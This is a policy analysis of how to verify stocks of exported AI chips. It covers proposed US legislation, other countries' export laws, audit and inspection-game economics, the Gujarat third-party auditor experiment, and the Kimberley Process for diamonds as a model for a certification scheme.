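A draft amendment that the House Rules Committee published in July 2025 broadened the definition of a "chip security mechanism". Timing a chip's replies to a server would still count, but so would regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site, or a periodic statement by an American company that all its chips were accounted for, provided the Commerce Department was satisfied with the company's control over them. Another draft from the House Rules Committee (2025), dated August, kept the reporting duty for licence holders but gave the department a year instead of 180 days to impose both requirements.

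The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The vote was probably unanimous partly because the new version demanded so little. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it did not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, and that it accepted existing security practices. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements of chips and changes of end user, and would let it waive some requirements if they harmed American competitiveness.

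Even so, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that month, calling the requirements untested and perhaps unworkable. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, adds that signals from the chip are the hardest of the permitted methods to evade, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found them the cheapest. If both findings are right, there is little reason to accept a sworn statement instead, especially since the companies most likely to prefer one are those whose chips are not where they should be.

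The bill then moved into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over 50 years. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version included it by November 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the compromise text. Eastland reported the next day that the chip measures had changed very little during negotiations, and that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

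That "or" matters because inventory monitoring could mean either a surprise count by inspectors or a spreadsheet that the operator emails once a year. As of 5 December 2026, the act had not become law. Congress had not published the final wording, both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. The Commerce Department would then have to write the rules on what counts.

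Even in its strictest form, the act would cover only exported chips. The government would not learn from it how many chips are in American data centres, and nobody would gain the ability to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a tougher bill for 2027 that would require an advanced processor to verify a licence before it could connect.

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, is better suited to finding undeclared stock. The Senate has passed it and sent it to the House. It would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Someone repacking servers in a warehouse would not appear in any declaration, but the payments would give a worker who saw it a reason to report it.

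### Laws in other countries

A certificate is only as reliable as the weakest law among the participating countries, because smugglers can route chips through the country that has it. Other countries' laws differ from American ones in what triggers a duty to report, and they generally cover less.

Malaysia seems closest to requiring data centres to declare their stock of AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose the AI processors they import and the power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The power figures could be used to check the chip declarations. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a site that declares 1,000 of them should need roughly a megawatt or two, including its other equipment and cooling. A draw of ten megawatts could indicate undeclared chips. This is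 one of the few legal requirements anywhere that could reveal such chips, though only at sites the government already knows about.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice for the export, transit or transhipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. A Chinese-designed chip passing through a Malaysian port would not need this permit, because the definition depends on origin. Under American law, the requirements depend on the chip's performance and the buyer's ultimate parent company.

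In Singapore, the duty depends mainly on whether the goods are on a national control list. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires a permit to export listed goods, and its catch-all clause covers unlisted goods linked to weapons of mass destruction. The government has said it has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The charge carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a wilful breach of US export controls. A first offence under Singapore's export law carries up to two years.

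Making a false end-user statement is a serious crime in Singapore, which would help a certification scheme. But the offence is deceiving the seller, so if the seller knew the statement was false, a prosecutor would need a different charge.

Taiwan, where foundries make most of the world's advanced AI chips, requires permits to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to the list of entities that exporters need a permit to supply. The European Union has a common list of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each member state issues its own licences and sets its own penalties. European certificates could therefore be backed by up to 27 different standards of enforcement.

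China is a harder case because its law restricts what its companies can tell foreigners. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign law-enforcement body. In July 2025 China's internet regulator also summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, though Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A Chinese data centre operator that answered an American auditor's questions might satisfy the American government but break Chinese law. Export controls alone cannot resolve this conflict, but a multilateral agreement that China had signed could.

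When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licences for the five newly controlled countries, it considers how effective their export controls are and how well they cooperate with American enforcement. It threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. This resembles the peer review and trade bans of a Kimberley-style scheme, except that one country does all the reviewing.

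### The groups that already exist

No shared certificate for AI chips exists. Two existing groups of states come up as possible homes for one, and neither follows individual chips.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, has 42 members that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods. Members decide for themselves whether to license a sale, and they exchange information on some transfers and refusals. The arrangement could help members agree on a definition of an advanced AI chip, which the national laws badly need. But decisions require consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block them. The non-members include Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, China, which is the main destination for smuggled chips, and Singapore and Malaysia, which are on the route between the two.

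Pax Silica is newer and has a more suitable membership. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel, to cooperate on securing AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its founding declaration is a political statement that creates no register of chips, no common export document and no inspectors. Membership also does not seem to have earned much trust from the US government. Less than a year after the launch, BIS put Singapore on its list of diversion risks and left Israeli chip designers unable to qualify as authorised.

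## Theory and a field experiment on self-reporting and audits

Today's export rules mostly start with what a company reports about its own chips, and a multilateral scheme would add what a state reports about its companies. Economists have worked out when parties making such reports have a reason to tell the truth. A team of economists has also tested ways to make reports more honest, in an experiment with working auditors in India.

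### What it takes to make someone confess

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts with people who can gain by doing something harmful. An authority examines some of them at random and fines the ones it catches. Someone who cares only about how much money they can expect to gain or lose will commit the harmful act if the gain is at least as large as the chance of getting caught times the fine.

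Kaplow and Shavell then let people confess in exchange for a smaller but certain fine and no examination. Anyone who stays silent faces the same risk as before. People therefore confess only if the fine for confessing is no larger than the chance of getting caught times the fine for hiding. If the authority sets the fine for confessing at exactly that amount, just as many people break the rule as before, but the authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess. It must still examine some of those who stay silent, because otherwise nobody would pay anything to confess.

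Suppose a company holds smuggled chips worth $10 million, a new chip registry asks it to declare them, and the authorities have a 4% chance of finding them otherwise. If the company would lose the chips by declaring them, it has a reason to declare only if the total penalty for hiding them is at least $250 million. If it could keep them for a $100,000 fee, a total penalty of $2.5 million would be enough. An amnesty would therefore bring more undeclared chips into a registry than confiscation would, although smugglers who expected another amnesty would have less reason to stop.

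Reports in Kaplow and Shavell's model are admissions of wrongdoing, whereas most reports under a Kimberley-style certification scheme would state that everything is in order. Honest and dishonest states can both easily make that statement, so other members learn very little from it alone. In the model, the authority still has to examine the people who claim to have done nothing wrong.

### The deterrence condition

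Cheating is unprofitable on average when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. If inspectors audit 1 site in 20 and an audit finds 80% of violations, the chance of getting caught is 5% × 80% = 4%, so the penalty must exceed 25 times the gain. A reseller that could make $3 million by diverting a shipment would have to face a penalty of more than $75 million.

A shell company with $100,000 in the bank cannot pay such a fine. Kaplow and Shavell's model caps the fine at what a person owns, and with a cap this low no audit rate is high enough, because the company would gain more than the fine even if it were certain to be caught. A scheme would need another threat, such as prison for the people behind the company or a fine for a larger firm that sold to it carelessly.

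Actual inspection rates are far below 1 in 20. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), the bureau selected 174 of the 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024 for a check after delivery, about 1 in 10,000. If it chose shipments at random and found 80% of the violations among those it checked, the penalty would have to be nearly 13,000 times the gain. That overstates the problem for AI chips, because the figures cover all goods and the bureau picks shipments that look risky. A large order of chips is presumably much more likely to be checked than a box of machine parts.

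The audit also found that 99 of the 642 checks selected between 2020 and 2024 were still open in the bureau's system, and that officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on the bureau's watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. Because smugglers weigh the chance of a penalty, unread inspection reports weaken deterrence.

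### Why inspectors should announce their plans

The calculation so far treats the audit rate as fixed, but an inspector chooses it, and the inspected party can try to guess it. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the game theory of this problem, a field that began with work on arms control in the 1960s.

A simple version has one inspector and one data-centre operator, with the numbers used above: an inspection finds 80% of violations and the penalty is 25 times the gain. If the operator always complied, the inspector would save money by not visiting, but then the operator would cheat. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The inspector visits 5% of the time, which makes cheating and complying equally attractive to the operator. The operator still cheats, but just often enough to make a visit worth its cost. If a visit costs $10,000 and catching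 a violation is worth $1 million to the inspector, the operator cheats 1.25% of the time.

The inspector can do better by announcing a rate and sticking to it, which Avenhaus and his co-authors call leadership. If it commits to visiting slightly more than 5% of the time, and the operator believes it, the operator's best choice is to comply every time. But the inspector must then keep paying for visits even though it expects to find nothing. A finance ministry could easily take several years of clean reports as a reason to cut the budget, and the operator would then have a reason to cheat again. An agreement on chips should therefore probably fix a minimum number of inspections instead of letting each year's budget determine the number.

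The timing of inspections also matters. If an agency can afford ten visits a year and has visibly made all ten by October, operators know they won't be inspected again until January. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the inspector's aims as deterring violations and, if that fails, detecting them as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. Fast detection is especially important for chips, because a training run may finish within a few months.

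### How many chips to check

An inspector does not have to see every chip. Suppose a registry lists a large stock, and a share *f* of the chips is missing. If the inspector picks one entry at random and asks to see the chip, the chance that it is there is 1 − *f*. If the inspector picks *n* entries, the chance that all the chips are there is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

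detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the stock is missing, 300 random checks find a gap with about 95% probability. If 10% is missing, 29 checks are enough. For small shares, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the missing fraction.

Random audits appear to take little effort because the formula does not include the size of the stock. Three hundred checks detect a 1% shortfall as well among a million chips as among 50,000. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, and 10,000 H100s running at a third of their rated 16-bit speed could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under a year. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 chips were missing from a million.

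Inspectors would also have to spread their checks across many sites. If a country has 50 equally large data centres and all the missing chips came from one of them, inspectors who make 300 checks, 60 at each of five sites, have only a 10% chance of visiting the right one. Checking more chips at the same five sites would not improve that chance. The cost of an inspection programme therefore depends more on the number of visits than on the number of chips checked.

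The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every fake. If they recognise a fake only half the time and their errors are independent, the 300 checks find a 1% gap with 78% probability instead of 95%. In practice the errors are likely to be linked, since a forged label that gets past an inspector once will probably do so again. US prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers.

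Avellar and Grunewald suggest a check that is harder to stage. The US Commerce Department would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff could examine it without the owner present. Data centres already replace broken chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056 they cite, so a few extra removals should not be much of a burden. The sampling formula also applies to these requests, each of which counts as one check. The method needs a registry of serial numbers to draw from, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip.

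As with any audit of a register, none of this finds chips that were never registered. If a country has 100,000 registered chips, all where they should be, and 20,000 unregistered ones, *f* is zero, because it is the share of registered chips that are missing.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) faces the same difficulty in its plan to inspect random samples of chips for traces of forbidden training runs. Like the registry proposals, the plan therefore relies on chip-producing countries to account for every chip. That accounting would come too late for the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that Shavit notes had already been sold by 2023, and governments may be unable to locate some of them. The plan could not reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on these missing chips.

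To look for undeclared stock, inspectors have to sample from a list that the cheat did not write, such as records of factory shipments or large electricity users. The same formula would apply, but each check might mean investigating a whole building.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm they hired. The rules looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

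Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements for the fees they received.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

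- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more (52,500 rupees for the more accurate half, 35,000 for the worst quarter).

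The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of these plants too. Auditors had reported 93% of them as within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59% above it. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

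The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This is good evidence that the terms of the job caused the difference, rather than more honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the way the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits made every plant more likely to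 be caught, but it was mainly the dirtiest plants that faced a serious penalty and therefore cut their pollution.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

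The finding on plants that did not file is less prominent but matters just as much for chips. Roughly 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or were not really covered by the rule, but others risked a penalty. The reform made declarations more truthful but did not significantly change the share of plants that filed them. There are signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were among those that did not file.

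### Accredited auditors for chip exports

Aarne and Grunewald propose using private auditors to check exported chips in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 checks a year on all kinds of goods. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited audit firm. The auditor would make random visits to data centres, compare the number of servers with the records, examine a few closely and report suspected diversion. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan and could penalise a firm that did not carry it out. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and even chip manufacturers could apply for accreditation. The accreditation system does not exist yet.

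Aarne and Grunewald estimate that if auditors visited larger sites more often, about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005% of the purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 an inspection, which seems low for a visit that may involve international travel, but the programme would still be cheap at ten times the cost.

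Small sites are a possible weakness. With 70 inspections a month, or 420 in six months, auditors who chose sites strictly in proportion to the number of chips would have a 95% chance of visiting a data centre with 7,000 of the million chips in that time, but only a 19% chance of visiting one with 500. A smuggler who knew this would buy through many small sites. Auditors could respond by setting a minimum visit rate for every site, but this would cost more.

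The Gujarat results are most relevant to who hires the auditor. Under the proposal, the importer hires a government-accredited auditor, as the audited party did in Gujarat's original system. An auditor that reported a missing server could lose the importer as a customer, and perhaps other customers who heard about it. Accreditation lets BIS punish a bad auditor, but Gujarat's regulator had that power too.

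BIS could keep the private auditors but assign them at random, pay them from a levy on chip imports, and send a second team to repeat a fifth of the inspections. If the repeat inspections cost the same as the first ones, Aarne and Grunewald's cost estimate would rise from $2.5 million to $3 million a year per million chips. These costs are small, so there is little financial reason to let importers choose their auditors.

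Chips are harder to audit than pollution for two reasons. An operator could move chips between buildings before a repeat visit a week or two later, so the second team would have to come quickly or visit several sites on the same day. The bribes could also be far larger. The flat fee in Gujarat was worth about $900 per audit, and the experiment cannot show whether auditors on similar terms would turn down a share of a multimillion-dollar shipment. A large inspection company would have more to lose from a scandal than a small local firm, though Duflo and colleagues point out that concern for reputation has not reliably kept reporting honest even in concentrated American markets.

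### When the state is the cheat

Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate reports and could cut off a plant's electricity, but a state that reports on itself may want neither accurate reports nor punishment. Suppose a government asks a company to keep 20,000 chips off the register for a military project. The company need not fear a domestic penalty, because the government that would impose it gave the order. Officials can warn the company before a visit, appoint cooperative inspectors and stamp whatever papers the chips need. Other members will receive a declaration from the company and another from the state confirming it, but the second is not independent evidence because the same people decided the content of both.

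Paying auditors from a common pool does not solve this if the government controls the pool, and neither does assigning them at random if the government chose the candidates, so the auditors have to answer to someone outside the country.

A government can collude without giving an order. It may ignore violations because chip resellers bring investment and trade. It also has a reason not to investigate thoroughly, because every violation it finds is a failure it must report to the other members. If a state reports no violations, the other members can't tell from its declaration whether its companies are honest or its inspectors are idle.

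Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that inspectors compare the register with foreign factory and customs records, which makes collusion harder. This check is less effective against a country that makes its own AI chips, because that country controls both the factory figures and the register. It is therefore strongest against countries that import all their chips and weakest against China, which designs and makes some of its own.

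Outside inspectors can still miss what a state hides at sites they don't visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s, which Avellar and Grunewald attribute partly to the agency relying heavily on routine facility inspections. The agency later began using a wider range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities.

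The deterrence condition also changes, because the penalty now depends on other governments. Suppose outside inspectors have a 4% chance of catching a violation, and the other members have an even chance of agreeing to punish it. The chance of a penalty is then 2%, so the penalty must be more than 50 times the gain to deter a violation. The gain may be a military advantage that a government values very highly. The obvious penalty is a ban on chip sales, but this would hurt the governments and companies that sell the chips, and would have little effect on a state that already can't buy them.

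Shavit gives a more hopeful example from the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was observing the same limits. A state in such a treaty has a reason to stay honest that does not depend on a vote, because if it cheats, the other side can stop complying. But this works only between states that want to limit each other. The United States and China might eventually make such a bargain over computing power, but a small country that imports a few thousand chips has nothing comparable to offer or lose.

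### When states review each other

Peer review, which the Kimberley Process uses, makes other governments the auditors. Their incentives partly resemble those of the auditors that Gujarat's plants hired. A government that writes a harsh report this year can expect a harsh one when its own turn comes, so two governments with something to hide do best by going easy on each other. An honest reviewer also has to face the diplomatic quarrel alone, while all the members share the benefit.

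A rival government, by contrast, wants to find violations and may exaggerate them or use the visit to spy, which gives the host a defensible reason to refuse it entry. A team of inspectors from one friendly and one rival government would probably work better than inspectors from either alone, especially if the team had to record serial numbers and take photographs that a third government could check.

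The members could also borrow from the Gujarat reforms by choosing reviewers by lot, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the visits. Choosing by lot would help less in a small group. If only six members have large data centres, and only they have the expertise to inspect one, each will soon review a government that recently reviewed it.

A review, even a frank one, deters violations only if a penalty can follow. If the members decide on penalties by consensus and the accused state has a vote, that state can block its own punishment, so the chance of a penalty is close to zero no matter how many chips the reviewers checked.

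## The Kimberley Process for rough diamonds

The Kimberley Process has relied on peer review and consensus since 2003. It has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union counted as one participant, according to Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026). They mine about 99.8% of the world's rough diamonds, according to Hindustan Times' *India to take charge of UN-backed Kimberley Process on January 1* (2025).

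### From UN sanctions to a worldwide certificate

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo used diamonds to pay for their wars. In 1998 the UN Security Council banned trade in Angolan diamonds unless they had a certificate from the Angolan government, which was fighting the rebel movement UNITA. The ban had little effect because rebels could smuggle their stones into neighbouring countries, whose exports needed no certificate (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024, *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*).

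In March 2000 the Fowler Report, a study by a panel of UN experts, described how private traders and government officials were breaking the sanctions. Some officials ignored the illegal trade and others took part in it. The Security Council then required certificates for Sierra Leone's diamonds too, and in 2001 it banned Liberia's outright. Smugglers could still get around these rules because each covered only one country.

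Honest producers also had a lot to lose if shoppers turned against all diamonds. In May 2000, South Africa, Botswana and Namibia called a meeting of governments, companies and campaigners in Kimberley, South Africa. That December, the UN General Assembly asked for a worldwide scheme based mainly on national ones. *WDC newsletter 43*, published by the World Diamond Council, the industry's main lobby, says this wording was deliberately vague and led to the lack of a uniform certificate. Ministers and officials from 37 delegations launched the scheme in November 2002, and it took effect on 1 January 2003.

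GAO's *International Trade* (2002), an audit for the US Congress, identified weaknesses in the Kimberley Process before it launched. The draft scheme had firm rules for shipments crossing a border but only recommendations for controls between the mine and the first export. After import, it relied on a voluntary industry system. When the scheme began, dealers could pass off conflict diamonds as existing stock, and the draft did not provide for an outside audit of the scheme's administration. The State Department replied that negotiators could not realistically have won tighter controls before the launch, and that members could improve the scheme with experience.

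### How a parcel travels

The founding document of the Kimberley Process, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), recommends that governments license diamond diggers and dealers and legally require dealers to keep daily records for five years, but a country can ignore these recommendations and remain a member.

The firm rules begin at export, when the exporter takes the stones to a government office. The office issues a numbered certificate that travels with them in a tamper-resistant container. The certificate lists the exporter, the importer, the number of parcels, the weight in carats, the value in dollars and the dates of issue and expiry. It must name the country where the stones were mined only if they all came from the same country. The founding document encourages officials to ask the exporter for a declaration that the stones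 are not conflict diamonds. Conflict diamonds are stones that rebels or their allies use to finance a war against a legitimate government.

When the parcel arrives, the importing country must require a valid certificate and confirm receipt to the exporting country, quoting the certificate number, the number of parcels and the weight. If no confirmation comes, the exporting country knows that the parcel may have gone somewhere else. The scheme recommends, but does not require, that the importing country open the parcel to compare the stones with the certificate. Members may not trade rough diamonds with non-members.

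A single certificate can cover many stones. In 2021, about 48,500 certificates covered exports of 418 million carats, worth $47 billion (Kimberley Process, 2025). The average certificate covered 8,600 carats, or 1.7 kilograms of diamonds, worth nearly $1 million.

Each member also publishes its imports and exports every quarter and its production every six months. These figures can reveal laundering, because no country can honestly export more than it has mined, imported and held in stock.

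If there are credible signs that a member is seriously breaking the rules, other members can send a review mission. The member under review has to agree to the visit and to the team's size, composition and terms of reference. The report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website, and everyone is supposed to keep it confidential. Members later added routine visits by invitation, and the teams can be frank. One that reviewed the United States in 2005 recommended that American officials start opening export parcels.

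Changing the rules requires consensus, like every other decision. If members cannot agree, the founding document provides only for the chair to hold consultations.

### What mixing and cutting destroy

The scheme defines a shipment's "country of provenance" narrowly, as the last member that exported it, which may be far from the mine.

Suppose a dealer in Dubai buys 1,000 carats of rough diamonds each from Angola, Russia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each parcel has a certificate that names its country. He sorts all the stones by size and quality, then sells 500 carats of small ones to a buyer in Mumbai. The United Arab Emirates issues a new certificate for this parcel as one of mixed origin. That certificate does not have to list the countries the stones came from, their proportions, or the earlier certificates.

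GAO found in 2002 that the world's rough diamond exports were worth three times its production, because dealers sell stones back and forth and keep re-sorting them. Experts may be able to identify the source of an unmixed parcel, but stones from several places are virtually untraceable once mixed. The Responsible Jewellery Council's *KPCS and SoW Training* confirms that dealers may mix stones after import as long as a written warranty accompanies each later sale.

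If the Dubai dealer mixed in 100 smuggled carats, they would show up only in his totals, because he would have bought 3,000 carats with papers and have 3,100 to sell. An inspector who compared his purchases, sales and stock might notice. National statistics would probably not reveal it, since the United Arab Emirates issued almost 16,000 export certificates in 2021.

Government controls under the Kimberley Process cover only diamonds that are unworked or "simply sawn, cleaved or bruted" (roughly shaped), so a cut and polished stone needs no certificate. Cutting also erases any identifying mark and makes the stone lighter, so nobody can match it to a certificate by weight. A smuggler with a cooperative cutter can therefore avoid the scheme.

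The industry has its own system for polished stones and jewellery. Sellers affirm on each invoice that they bought the diamonds from sources not involved in funding conflict. Trade associations can expel a member who doesn't comply, but the affirmation is still only the seller's own statement, usually based on the previous seller's.

### Did the scheme reduce conflict diamonds?

Before the scheme, estimates of conflict diamonds' share of the rough diamond trade ranged from 3% to 15% by value, according to GAO. By the end of 2025, the Kimberley Process said on its website that they made up less than 0.1% of world production, Hindustan Times reports.

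These figures are hard to compare. The older estimates were often based on what mines in rebel-held areas had previously been able to produce, and some industry experts thought the higher ones included ordinary smuggling. The figures also depend heavily on the definition of conflict diamonds. When a rebellion ends, diamonds from its former territory no longer count, even if diggers still smuggle all of them.

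Two of the main rebellions ended before the first Kimberley certificate was issued. Angolan troops broke up UNITA's conventional army in 1999 and killed its leader, Jonas Savimbi, in early 2002, and a ceasefire followed. The war in Sierra Leone also ended that year. IDEX Online reports that Eli Izhakoff, as head of the World Diamond Council, credited the Kimberley Process with helping to end both wars. The certificates came too late to have done that, but UN sanctions and publicity may have reduced the rebels' earnings.

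Binzel and colleagues try to separate the scheme's effect from the general return of peace. They divide Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and use geology and the courses of rivers to identify 689 where alluvial diamonds are likely. These are the diamonds that usually finance rebels, because diggers can extract them from riverbeds with simple tools. They then compare how often battles took place in the diamond squares and in the others between 1997 and 2013.

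In an average year from 1997 to 2000, 8.6% of the diamond squares had at least one battle, compared with 3.6% of the others. After 2001 the rate fell sharply in the diamond squares and stayed flat elsewhere. The study subtracts the change in the other squares from the change in the diamond squares, and estimates that the scheme reduced the rate by 5.5 percentage points in 2002–2005. That is about 38 fewer diamond squares with a battle each year.

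Two checks suggest that this was not just part of a continent-wide decline in conflict. Squares suitable for small-scale gold mining showed no similar fall, and the estimate was still 4.5 points after Binzel and colleagues allowed for each country's trend. Leaving out Angola and Sierra Leone cut the 2002–2005 estimate by about half and made it weakly significant. Without those countries, the estimates for the two later periods were stronger, at 4.0 and 4.5 points.

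This is probably the best evidence that the scheme did some good, but it is hard to credit certificates with the whole effect. The study treats 2002 as the scheme's first year because countries had begun preparing for it, but the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone also ended that year. Leaving out those two countries still leaves the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia, where major wars formally ended in 2003. Allowing for national trends helps less than it seems to, because if armies had been fighting over the diamond fields, peace would reduce battles there the most, whatever had caused it. The effect is also larger in later years partly because fighting increased in the other squares.

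The peer-reviewed study *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (Borsky and Leiter, 2022) found that two countries traded more rough diamonds when both were members, and that the scheme reduced exports from countries with ongoing internal conflicts, as its founders intended. However, trade figures leave out smuggled diamonds. A country's recorded exports would also fall if traders carried its diamonds over the border and exported them as the neighbour's.

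### Figures that did not add up

The statistics have exposed at least one flagrant case. In 2004 the scheme expelled the Republic of Congo, which could not explain why it was exporting far more diamonds than it could mine or had imported. Signs of the problem were already visible in 1996, when importers recorded $648 million of rough diamonds from the country, though GAO listed it among countries with no mining potential.

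The United States, which mines almost no diamonds, had a similar problem. GAO's *Conflict Diamonds* (2006) found that the country had reported exporting about 3 million carats more than it imported in 2003. By 2005 the Census Bureau had reduced the gap to under 300,000 carats, largely by correcting its records. In some cases, exporters had classified polished diamonds and jewellery as rough stones. Most of the apparent laundering therefore seems to have been bad bookkeeping, though officials could not explain the rest. If clerical errors are this common, a mismatch is weak evidence of smuggling, and actual smuggling is harder to detect.

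American officials did not do the checks that might have settled the question. In 2004 the United States confirmed receipt of only 36 of the 1,466 shipments that Belgium sent it, or about 2%, while other countries confirmed 95% of theirs. The US government had left confirming receipt to importers, and no agency tracked whether they did it. Customs randomly selected less than 1% of rough diamond shipments for physical inspection. Two freight companies that issued about half of all US certificates in 2005 did not look inside the parcels.

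On two occasions, US customs opened every rough diamond shipment arriving at New York's JFK airport, the entry point for about 85% of US imports, and found that importers mostly complied with the rules. But weighing a parcel and checking its papers does not establish where the stones were mined.

The American figures remained inconsistent. In 2012, IDEX Online noted that Kimberley Process data showed US net imports of 1.8 million carats for 2004–2010, while US government data showed net exports of 2 million carats.

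Production and export figures that match exactly can also be a bad sign. *Loupe Holes*, a report on illicit diamonds in the scheme, notes that Sierra Leone reported identical figures for the two in 2005, 2006 and 2007. It concludes that the authorities had no credible data on what the country could produce. If officials copy the export total into the production column, comparing the two will never reveal foreign stones smuggled into the exports.

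The paperwork has since improved. In 2021 members counted 48,491 certificates for exports and 48,327 for imports, a difference of 0.3%, which shipments in transit at year-end could explain. This suggests that certified parcels generally arrive. But the counts can't be used to detect stones that crossed a border without a certificate, or that smugglers added to a parcel before its first certificate was issued.

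### Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela, Zimbabwe and the Central African Republic

The Kimberley Process was meant for cases like Côte d'Ivoire, where rebels held the diamond fields in the north. The UN imposed an embargo in 2005, and the Kimberley Process passed a resolution to keep the stones out of legal trade. But investigations by the UN and the campaign group Global Witness found that smugglers were still getting the stones into legal trade.

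Venezuela stopped issuing certificates in 2005, but miners kept digging and smugglers took the stones to neighbouring countries. In 2008 the other members let Venezuela suspend its own diamond trade instead of expelling it, but the suspension had little effect on people who were already trading illegally.

Zimbabwe did the most damage to the scheme's reputation. Thousands of people rushed to the Marange diamond fields after a discovery there in 2006, and in 2008 police and soldiers drove them out, killing dozens of unarmed diggers. Because the killers worked for the government, the stones were not conflict diamonds under the scheme's definition. In 2009 members barred exports from Marange unless a monitor approved them, then argued about when to lift the restriction until November 2011, when they agreed to let exports resume.

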